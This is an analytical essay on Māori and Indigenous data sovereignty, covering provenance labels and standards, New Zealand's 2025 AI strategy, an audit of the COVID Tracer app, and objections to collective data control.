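Repositories can use a more concrete tool, the labels of Local Contexts, an organisation co-founded by Jane Anderson of New York University. The labels address a problem with copyright. The person who made a recording usually owns it, and the community whose song is on the tape may have no legal say. In the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify world’s …* (2025), Anderson also blamed copyright law for the poor records of Indigenous collections, because the copyright holder's name is the one that people record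 and remember.

A Local Contexts label is a metadata tag shown in the digital record of an item or dataset, alongside details such as title and date. The two main types, Traditional Knowledge Labels and Biocultural Labels, show users what may be shared and how, for instance for non-commercial purposes only. The Passamaquoddy Tribe used Traditional Knowledge Labels to add information to the US Library of Congress's sparse records of a war song. Institutions can also attach a Notice to show that information about origins or permissions is missing.

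Royal Society Te Apārangi gives a New Zealand example. When the institute Plant & Food Research assembled the first bilberry genome, it added a Biocultural Notice because the samples came from the Sámi region of Finland. A plant breeder who finds the genome learns that Sámi rights apply to it. The Notice neither grants nor refuses permission, so the breeder would have to ask.

The breeder could also ignore it. A tag does not lock a file or change who owns the copyright, and anyone who copies the data without its metadata leaves the tag behind. Labels therefore depend on users' goodwill or on a rule that requires compliance, such as a grant condition of the Australian kind. Control over storage is a stronger safeguard. In 2019 the Department of Conservation moved the genome of the kākāpō, a native parrot, from Amazon's servers in Sydney to a facility in New Zealand, although the decision was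 still the government's.

The IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* addresses the problem of lost metadata. Provenance here means where data came from and what has happened to it since. According to the abstract, the practice sets out the core details to record, how to embed them digitally, and when, where and in what format to disclose them. One aim is to let different databases exchange these details, so that a dataset stays linked to a people when it moves. The practice covers historical collections as well as new data. It is voluntary, and recording a people's connection to a dataset does not give them a veto over its use. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, called provenance "the first step" towards Indigenous control.

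The IEEE normally charges for its standards, but Canadian research funding made this one free for at least its first year. Anderson was vice-chair of the group, and Maui Hudson, who co-led the drafting of CARE, joined them for the Native Nations Institute's webinar on the standard, *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard*. The institute's account of the standard's origins does not mention Kukutai. The standard's aims match hers, but the visible credit goes to Carroll, Anderson and their colleagues.

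### From data to AI models

The same working group moved towards covering AI by defining "data actors" to include devices, applications and systems as well as people. It made the humans in charge responsible for how those systems handle data. According to the Native Nations Institute, a company that trains a generative AI model on Indigenous data should ensure that the data's provenance is recorded, and cannot pass responsibility to the software.

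In 2024, ten Māori researchers published principles of Māori algorithmic sovereignty in the *Data Science Journal*, with Paul Brown of Waikato as first author. Kukutai was not among them. The group reworked the six Māori data principles of 2018 to cover algorithms, and offered the new version as a way to examine systems already in use.

The extension matters because control over data does not give control over what others build with it. A hospital might use an algorithm to rank patients for elective surgery. Even if Māori had full authority over the patient records, the hospital could still choose the ranking rule alone, and deleting the records would not remove their influence on a model already trained on them. If the principles applied to the algorithm, rangatiratanga (authority) would cover the decision whether to use it. Whakapapa (relationships) would call for a record of which data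 went into it, who built it and why. Manaakitanga (reciprocity), which includes a rule against stigmatising analysis, would apply to the algorithm's scores.

Kukutai shares credit for the 2018 principles through Te Mana Raraunga, but Brown and his co-authors extended them. A year before that extension, she had taken a similar position in the Model, which called for Māori to have a right to question and influence government algorithms.

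Sterling and colleagues turned the Model into an audit tool and tried it on NZ COVID Tracer, the government's contact-tracing app. West reports that the app met 7 of the 24 criteria, partly met 8 and failed 9. The audit shows that outsiders can use the Model to assess software, but not that the government had used it. West finds more broadly that uptake of Māori data frameworks remains limited and that institutions treat them as optional.

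CARE has also reached developers of language tools. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) describe in *IKTRACE* a system they built to search academic writing for Indigenous knowledge, and name CARE among the principles they followed. They worked with Inuit partners in northern Canada to list nine subject areas, from food systems to governance, and Inuit participants defined terms in their own way. They then ran three kinds of language software over 417 documents about the Arctic, totalling about 31,000 pages. One method identified more than 100,000 names of people, places and organisations. An expert checked a fifth of these and accepted about 95 per cent of those checked.

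The partnership fits CARE well, and the team had a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute. Its handling of the documents is harder to reconcile with the principle of authority to control. Azin and colleagues used only publicly available texts, reasoning that this avoided protected knowledge. But the documents date back to 1990, and a report can be public without the consent of the community it describes. Academics with close ties to Indigenous communities checked the results. The team left validation by the communities themselves for later, before a planned chatbot draws on the material.

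## AI policy since 2024 and the dispute over practicality

In July 2025, New Zealand became the last OECD country to publish a national AI strategy. The strategy's main purpose was to persuade businesses to adopt AI faster, and its only coverage of Māori data is one short case study.

### The AI strategy and its draft

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) wrote *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An official information request led to the release of a draft with the same title, dating from May or June of that year.

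| Matter | Draft | Published strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Māori knowledge and Māori data | "which are taonga" | "both considered taonga" |
| Risk from AI | It can "undermine data sovereignty" | "loss of data sovereignty", especially from training on cultural knowledge without consent |
| Task of Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry | Developing policy on cultural intellectual property, with work due by 2026 | "Exploring ways" to support appropriate use and prevent misappropriation, with no date |
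| Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition model | Built from "ethically sourced" recordings | No mention of how the recordings were sourced |
| Te Tiriti | No mention | No mention |

The final text kept the taonga claim but weakened it. The draft had stated it as fact, whereas the final text uses the word "considered" without saying by whom. Stats NZ had made a similar change in 2021, when it wrote that data is a taonga "for some Māori".

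The draft of Te Puni Kōkiri's task had a deadline and was mostly about removing barriers to selling cultural intellectual property, with the benefits flowing back to Māori and the country. The published version dropped the deadline but added consent and the prevention of misappropriation, which are closer to Kukutai's concerns.

As critics have pointed out, the strategy never mentions Te Tiriti. The draft doesn't mention it either, so this was not a last-minute cut. By contrast, the Human Rights Commission, an independent Crown entity, included Te Tiriti in the full title of its paper, *AI and Digital Technologies*.

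MBIE defended a "light-touch" policy by arguing that uncertainty about future rules was holding businesses back. It judged that existing law on privacy, consumer protection and human rights could cover AI, because it mostly sets principles rather than singling out technologies, and that the government could amend it as new risks appeared. MBIE was also worried about slow uptake. In one survey, 68 per cent of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38 per cent in a separate Australian survey.

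This argument is reasonable for most firms, but it depends on existing law covering the harms that matter. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, Kukutai pointed out that the Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. A company that trained a model on old, out-of-copyright tribal histories might break no law, even if the iwi objected.

### Business guidance and the iwi leaders' safeguards

The government's advice to businesses is more specific than its strategy. data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI* uses much the same broad definition of Māori data as Te Mana Raraunga. It advises businesses to "avoid using Māori data for AI training without explicit permissions", to keep a person involved who can check for unintended consequences, and to have a way to stop using a tool that causes problems.

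The guidance is less clear about who decides. One tip is to involve Māori early so that they can "guide and decide what happens with their data", but another is only to invite "representation of Māori views". A firm could follow the second by adding one Māori adviser to a committee. The guidance is also voluntary, and data.govt.nz describes it as high-level and expected to be replaced by more detailed advice.

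Kukutai's name does not appear in the guidance. Its definition of Māori data governance and its advice on recording where data came from both closely follow the 2018 brief from the Te Mana Raraunga network. The guidance is therefore evidence of the network's influence, and of Kukutai's only as one of the network's founders.

Iwi leaders wanted firmer rules for the public service. In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga released an AI framework, which RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) describes as an addition to the Māori Data Governance Model. The framework calls for regular checks for bias, clear accountability, and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice emerges. Te Kāhui Raraunga also wanted the government to overhaul the Algorithm Charter, write a single AI policy for all agencies, set up an independent monitoring body and keep an open register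 of public-sector algorithms.

Kirikowhai Mikaere, the organisation's lead technician and a co-author of the Model, told RNZ that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction" and could make New Zealand known for ethical AI. RNZ's report does not mention Kukutai. Her visible connection is through the Model, which had already proposed a public register of algorithms. Te Kāhui Raraunga urged agencies to adopt the safeguards but could not compel them to.

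### The census and the 2026 election

In June 2025 the government announced that it would end the traditional census, which was last held in 2023. From 2030 Stats NZ will rely on administrative records, supported by an annual survey and targeted data collection.

This could repeat the problem of 2018, when linked records made up for missing people but not for missing iwi data. Kukutai acknowledged in *Science* that the linked records had been useful, and noted that iwi affiliation appears in the census but in only some other government datasets. A survey will not easily fill the gap for small groups. If it sampled one person in a hundred, it would reach about 20 members of an iwi of 2,000, too few to show much about their housing or health.

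The records have weaknesses too. In *‘Just because we can, does it mean we should?’*, Boey, Campbell-Meier and colleagues examined the Integrated Data Infrastructure, which Stats NZ uses to link the records. They point out that busy and sometimes untrained staff collect much of this information during routine dealings with the public, for purposes other than research. Māori authority over linked data becomes more important because fewer people will have a census form on which to describe themselves.

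The general election of 7 November 2026 left the direction of AI policy undecided. The governing coalition won 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon therefore needed the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, Daily Maverick's *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November. Labour, the main opposition party, had promised an Office of AI and an online safety regulator, according to Tukaki's *AI ON OUR TERMS* (2026). The light-touch approach is policy, not statute, so a new cabinet could change it without legislation.

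### Testing the Model on a COVID app

Officials will ask whether they can use these frameworks in practice, whichever parties govern. The most detailed test so far is the 2024 audit of the NZ COVID Tracer app. Kukutai helped develop the audit method and was one of the auditors.

The auditors drew 24 criteria from the Model's eight pillars. They read the app's privacy assessments, the instructions for contact tracers and a Cabinet briefing, and used interviews with people who had worked on the app or with it. They then used an online workshop to rate each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and to add comments. They did not calculate an overall score, because the ratings involved too much judgement for one to be meaningful.

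| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only necessary data | Met | Most data stayed on the user's phone |
| Obtain consent | Met | Officials could not compel anyone to hand over app data |
| Decentralise the system | Partly met | Once a user shared data, the ministry held it centrally and kept it for a relatively long time |
| Store data in New Zealand | Not met | The ministry's copies were on Amazon servers in Sydney |
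| Share decisions with Māori | Not met | Most of the documents list no engagement with Māori groups |

In their discussion, the auditors described seven criteria as met and nine as failed, as West reported, but only seven as partly met, not the eight West counted. They judged the remaining criterion, on consent to open Māori data, irrelevant because the ministry had not released any open data specific to Māori.

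Most of the criteria the app met are ordinary good privacy practice, such as collecting little data and asking permission first. Most of the nine it failed required Māori to have a role, for example in decisions, data standards or the return of data. This fits Kukutai's argument that privacy protection is necessary but insufficient. The developers had not set out to serve Māori data sovereignty, and one technology consultant described users' control over their own information as accidental.

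The audit shows that specialists can apply the Model to a real system using mostly official documents. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary official could, because one of the Model's authors helped run the test and nobody checked whether a second team would reach the same ratings. The app also predated the Model by three years, so its failures show how far it was from a later standard, not that officials tried to follow the Model and found it unworkable.

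Kremer and Kukutai (2025), in *The Māori Health Data Governance Model*, offered a checklist for health researchers and agencies. They ask these groups to include Māori at every stage, or to explain why they cannot and what they will do about it. The checklist is easier to follow than 24 criteria, although a team could keep explaining why it cannot include Māori instead of including them.

### Does the definition cover too much?

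The COVID app did not record ethnicity, so it could not identify which of its data was Māori. ARANZ, the archivists' association, described a more basic problem when advertising a workshop. It claimed that most organisations lack a working definition of Māori data and that no local council has a framework for governing it. These claims need some caution because they were promoting the workshop, but the problem is plausible, since under the official business definition a plumber whose customer list includes Māori names holds Māori data.

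In 2016, Hudson, Farrar and McLean suggested a narrower approach, in which an iwi would treat only culturally sensitive data as sovereign. Kukutai has not answered them directly in the *Science* essay or in her later work on privacy. In the Model, she and her co-authors took a broader approach and refused to exempt datasets with only a small share of Māori data.

*The Māori Data Privacy Framework* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful reply. The brief examines how well a set of privacy guidelines worked for one hapū, Ngāti Tiipa, which regards its genealogies, land records and oral histories as collective taonga. The brief separates these from names, email addresses and personal health data, over which the individual has authority. The plumber's list would belong to the second group, so the plumber would not need a tribe's permission to send an invoice.

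That makes the broad definition workable by separating what counts as Māori data from who controls it. It is also in tension with the argument about group harm, because if individuals have authority over health data, it is unclear on what basis a hapū could object to damaging statistics compiled from its members' records.

### Who speaks for the collective?

Boey and colleagues support greater Māori control but say that Māori "are not a monolith". An agency seeking permission may find an iwi, several hapū and many families with an interest in the same records, as well as Māori who have no active tie to any of these groups.

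The whole hapū of Ngāti Tiipa, including its families and three marae (communal meeting places), cares for its data. At a meeting in May 2024, the hapū decided to reconvene its rūnanga, a council that first met in 1862, as the authority over all its collective rights. An agency that wanted to use the hapū's genealogies would then know to ask the rūnanga.

The hapū also has to manage disagreements among its members. Its research into family lines uncovered trauma, often involving close relatives. Clark and colleagues describe plans to let registered descendants see their own direct line, but not other people's, and admit that this will require working through layers of relationships.

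This is a good answer for a group that can hold a meeting and accept the result, but it is less help when groups disagree with each other. Ngāti Tiipa is one of 33 iwi and hapū in the Waikato confederation, and the brief has no procedure for a dispute between them. In *Science*, Kukutai mentioned a label that alerts users when several communities have rights in the same data, but someone still has to decide between competing claims.

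### Can small hapū afford it?

West found that capability and capacity were uneven and that Māori-led data infrastructure needed long-term investment. The problem is probably worst for hapū, which are smaller than iwi and, as Clark and colleagues point out, have received little attention in work on Māori data rights.

Ngāti Tiipa was an unusually favourable test case. It has its own research team and had worked on data sovereignty since 2018 with support from several research programmes. Kukutai belongs to the hapū and is first of the privacy framework's twelve authors and second of the brief's five. The hapū's researchers assessed the framework together with members of the team that wrote it.

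They worked through questions about the data, the hapū and the framework itself, which has four concepts: mana (authority), tapu (restriction), mauri (life force) and hau (vital essence). The questions helped them re-examine earlier decisions, although the concepts sometimes overlapped. They wanted the framework to cover relationships in more depth and to include practical examples and tips for getting started. The last two requests suggest that a hapū with no data team would struggle to use it as it stands.

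Clark and colleagues do not estimate what the work cost or how many hours it took. In her *Science* essay, Kukutai described some tools that could reduce the burden. Āhau, a Māori technology company, offers a free app in which families record their genealogy and keep it encrypted on their own devices or on a computer belonging to their kin group. A hapū using the app does not need to commission software, but somebody still has to enter the records, manage access and deal with upset relatives. Under the Model, the Crown would fund this work.

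### What can voluntary rules achieve?

The movement itself has made this objection most forcefully. In its submission on the draft Algorithm Charter (TMR 2020), Te Mana Raraunga complained that the charter left agencies to set up their own accountability processes, without independent oversight.

Researchers who use Stats NZ's linked data must satisfy the "Five Safes", a set of conditions that mainly protect confidentiality. Boey and colleagues note that Ngā Tikanga Paihere, which covers cultural appropriateness and relationships with Māori communities, remains a guideline. Researchers can therefore lose access for risking an individual's privacy, but are less likely to face consequences for ignoring the community they study.

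Kukutai largely accepts the criticism. She and Kremer wrote that the Model had "yet to be meaningfully implemented within health settings". In *Science*, she placed some of her examples at the "soft" end of data rights but argued that they were a foundation for more ambitious collective action. She concluded that the best defence "may well be Māori communities themselves".

Kukutai's strongest example is Te Hiku Media, a charitable organisation set up by far-north iwi. Anyone who wants to use its Māori speech software through the programming interface must sign a legally binding licence agreement, which forbids using it for surveillance, for building collections of Māori language data, or for anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. She offers this as a way to protect data without waiting for a new law.

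A contract works here because Te Hiku controls something other people want. It binds only those who sign, so it cannot stop a company from scraping recordings elsewhere. A hapū has no such bargaining power over records a ministry already holds, so the objection stands for those records until Parliament or a minister imposes a duty.

### Does control conflict with open data?

In the draft AI strategy, officials hoped that AI would "unlock latent power" in government datasets, and they praised the free public repository that helps people find them. They did not criticise Māori control, but requiring permission first would slow some of this work. Kukutai's *Science* essay came out more than a year earlier, so it is not a response to the draft.

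Kukutai generally holds that communities should set the terms of access, which may include openness. She described labels for research data, including one that signals willingness to collaborate and another that signals openness to commercial use. Three iwi have applied such labels to a national biodiversity database of plants, fungi and microbes. Scientists can still find the records and also learn which communities have an interest in them.

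Much of the material in Ngāti Tiipa's archive came from public libraries, historical newspapers and Māori Land Court minute books. The hapū added its own interpretation, connected the records to living descendants and put the more sensitive material behind a login, partly to prevent scraping. The original newspapers and minute books remain available to everyone, but the hapū controls the compiled version, which could reveal family connections that are hard to see in scattered documents.

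This arrangement places a fairly small burden on outside researchers. The conflict is more serious for data that exists only in government files, where a refusal could end a study. Kukutai has not explained how to weigh a community's refusal against a large benefit to other people, such as better cancer treatment.

### Does it give one group special authority?

David Seymour, leader of the coalition party ACT, made the general case against distinct Māori rights with his Treaty Principles Bill, which would have defined the Treaty's principles around equal rights for everyone. Parliament voted it down in April 2025. The bill was not about data, and neither Kukutai's *Science* essay nor the Ngāti Tiipa brief responds to it.

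Her essay contains the basis of a reply. New Zealand has no formal written constitution, and Kukutai describes Te Tiriti as its founding document. On this view, Māori authority over data comes from an agreement with the Crown, and equal citizenship does not cancel it. She also argues that individual data rights give everybody only limited protection, because large technology companies can make inferences about whole groups. Other groups might therefore want collective protection too, although they could not base a claim to it on Te Tiriti.

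The objection is weak against Ngāti Tiipa deciding who may log in to its own genealogies, since any family or club can restrict its records. It is more serious against a Chief Māori Data Steward with power over government agencies, because that office would exercise public authority on behalf of one part of the population. Supporters of such an office need the Treaty argument to succeed, and better practical tools cannot replace it.
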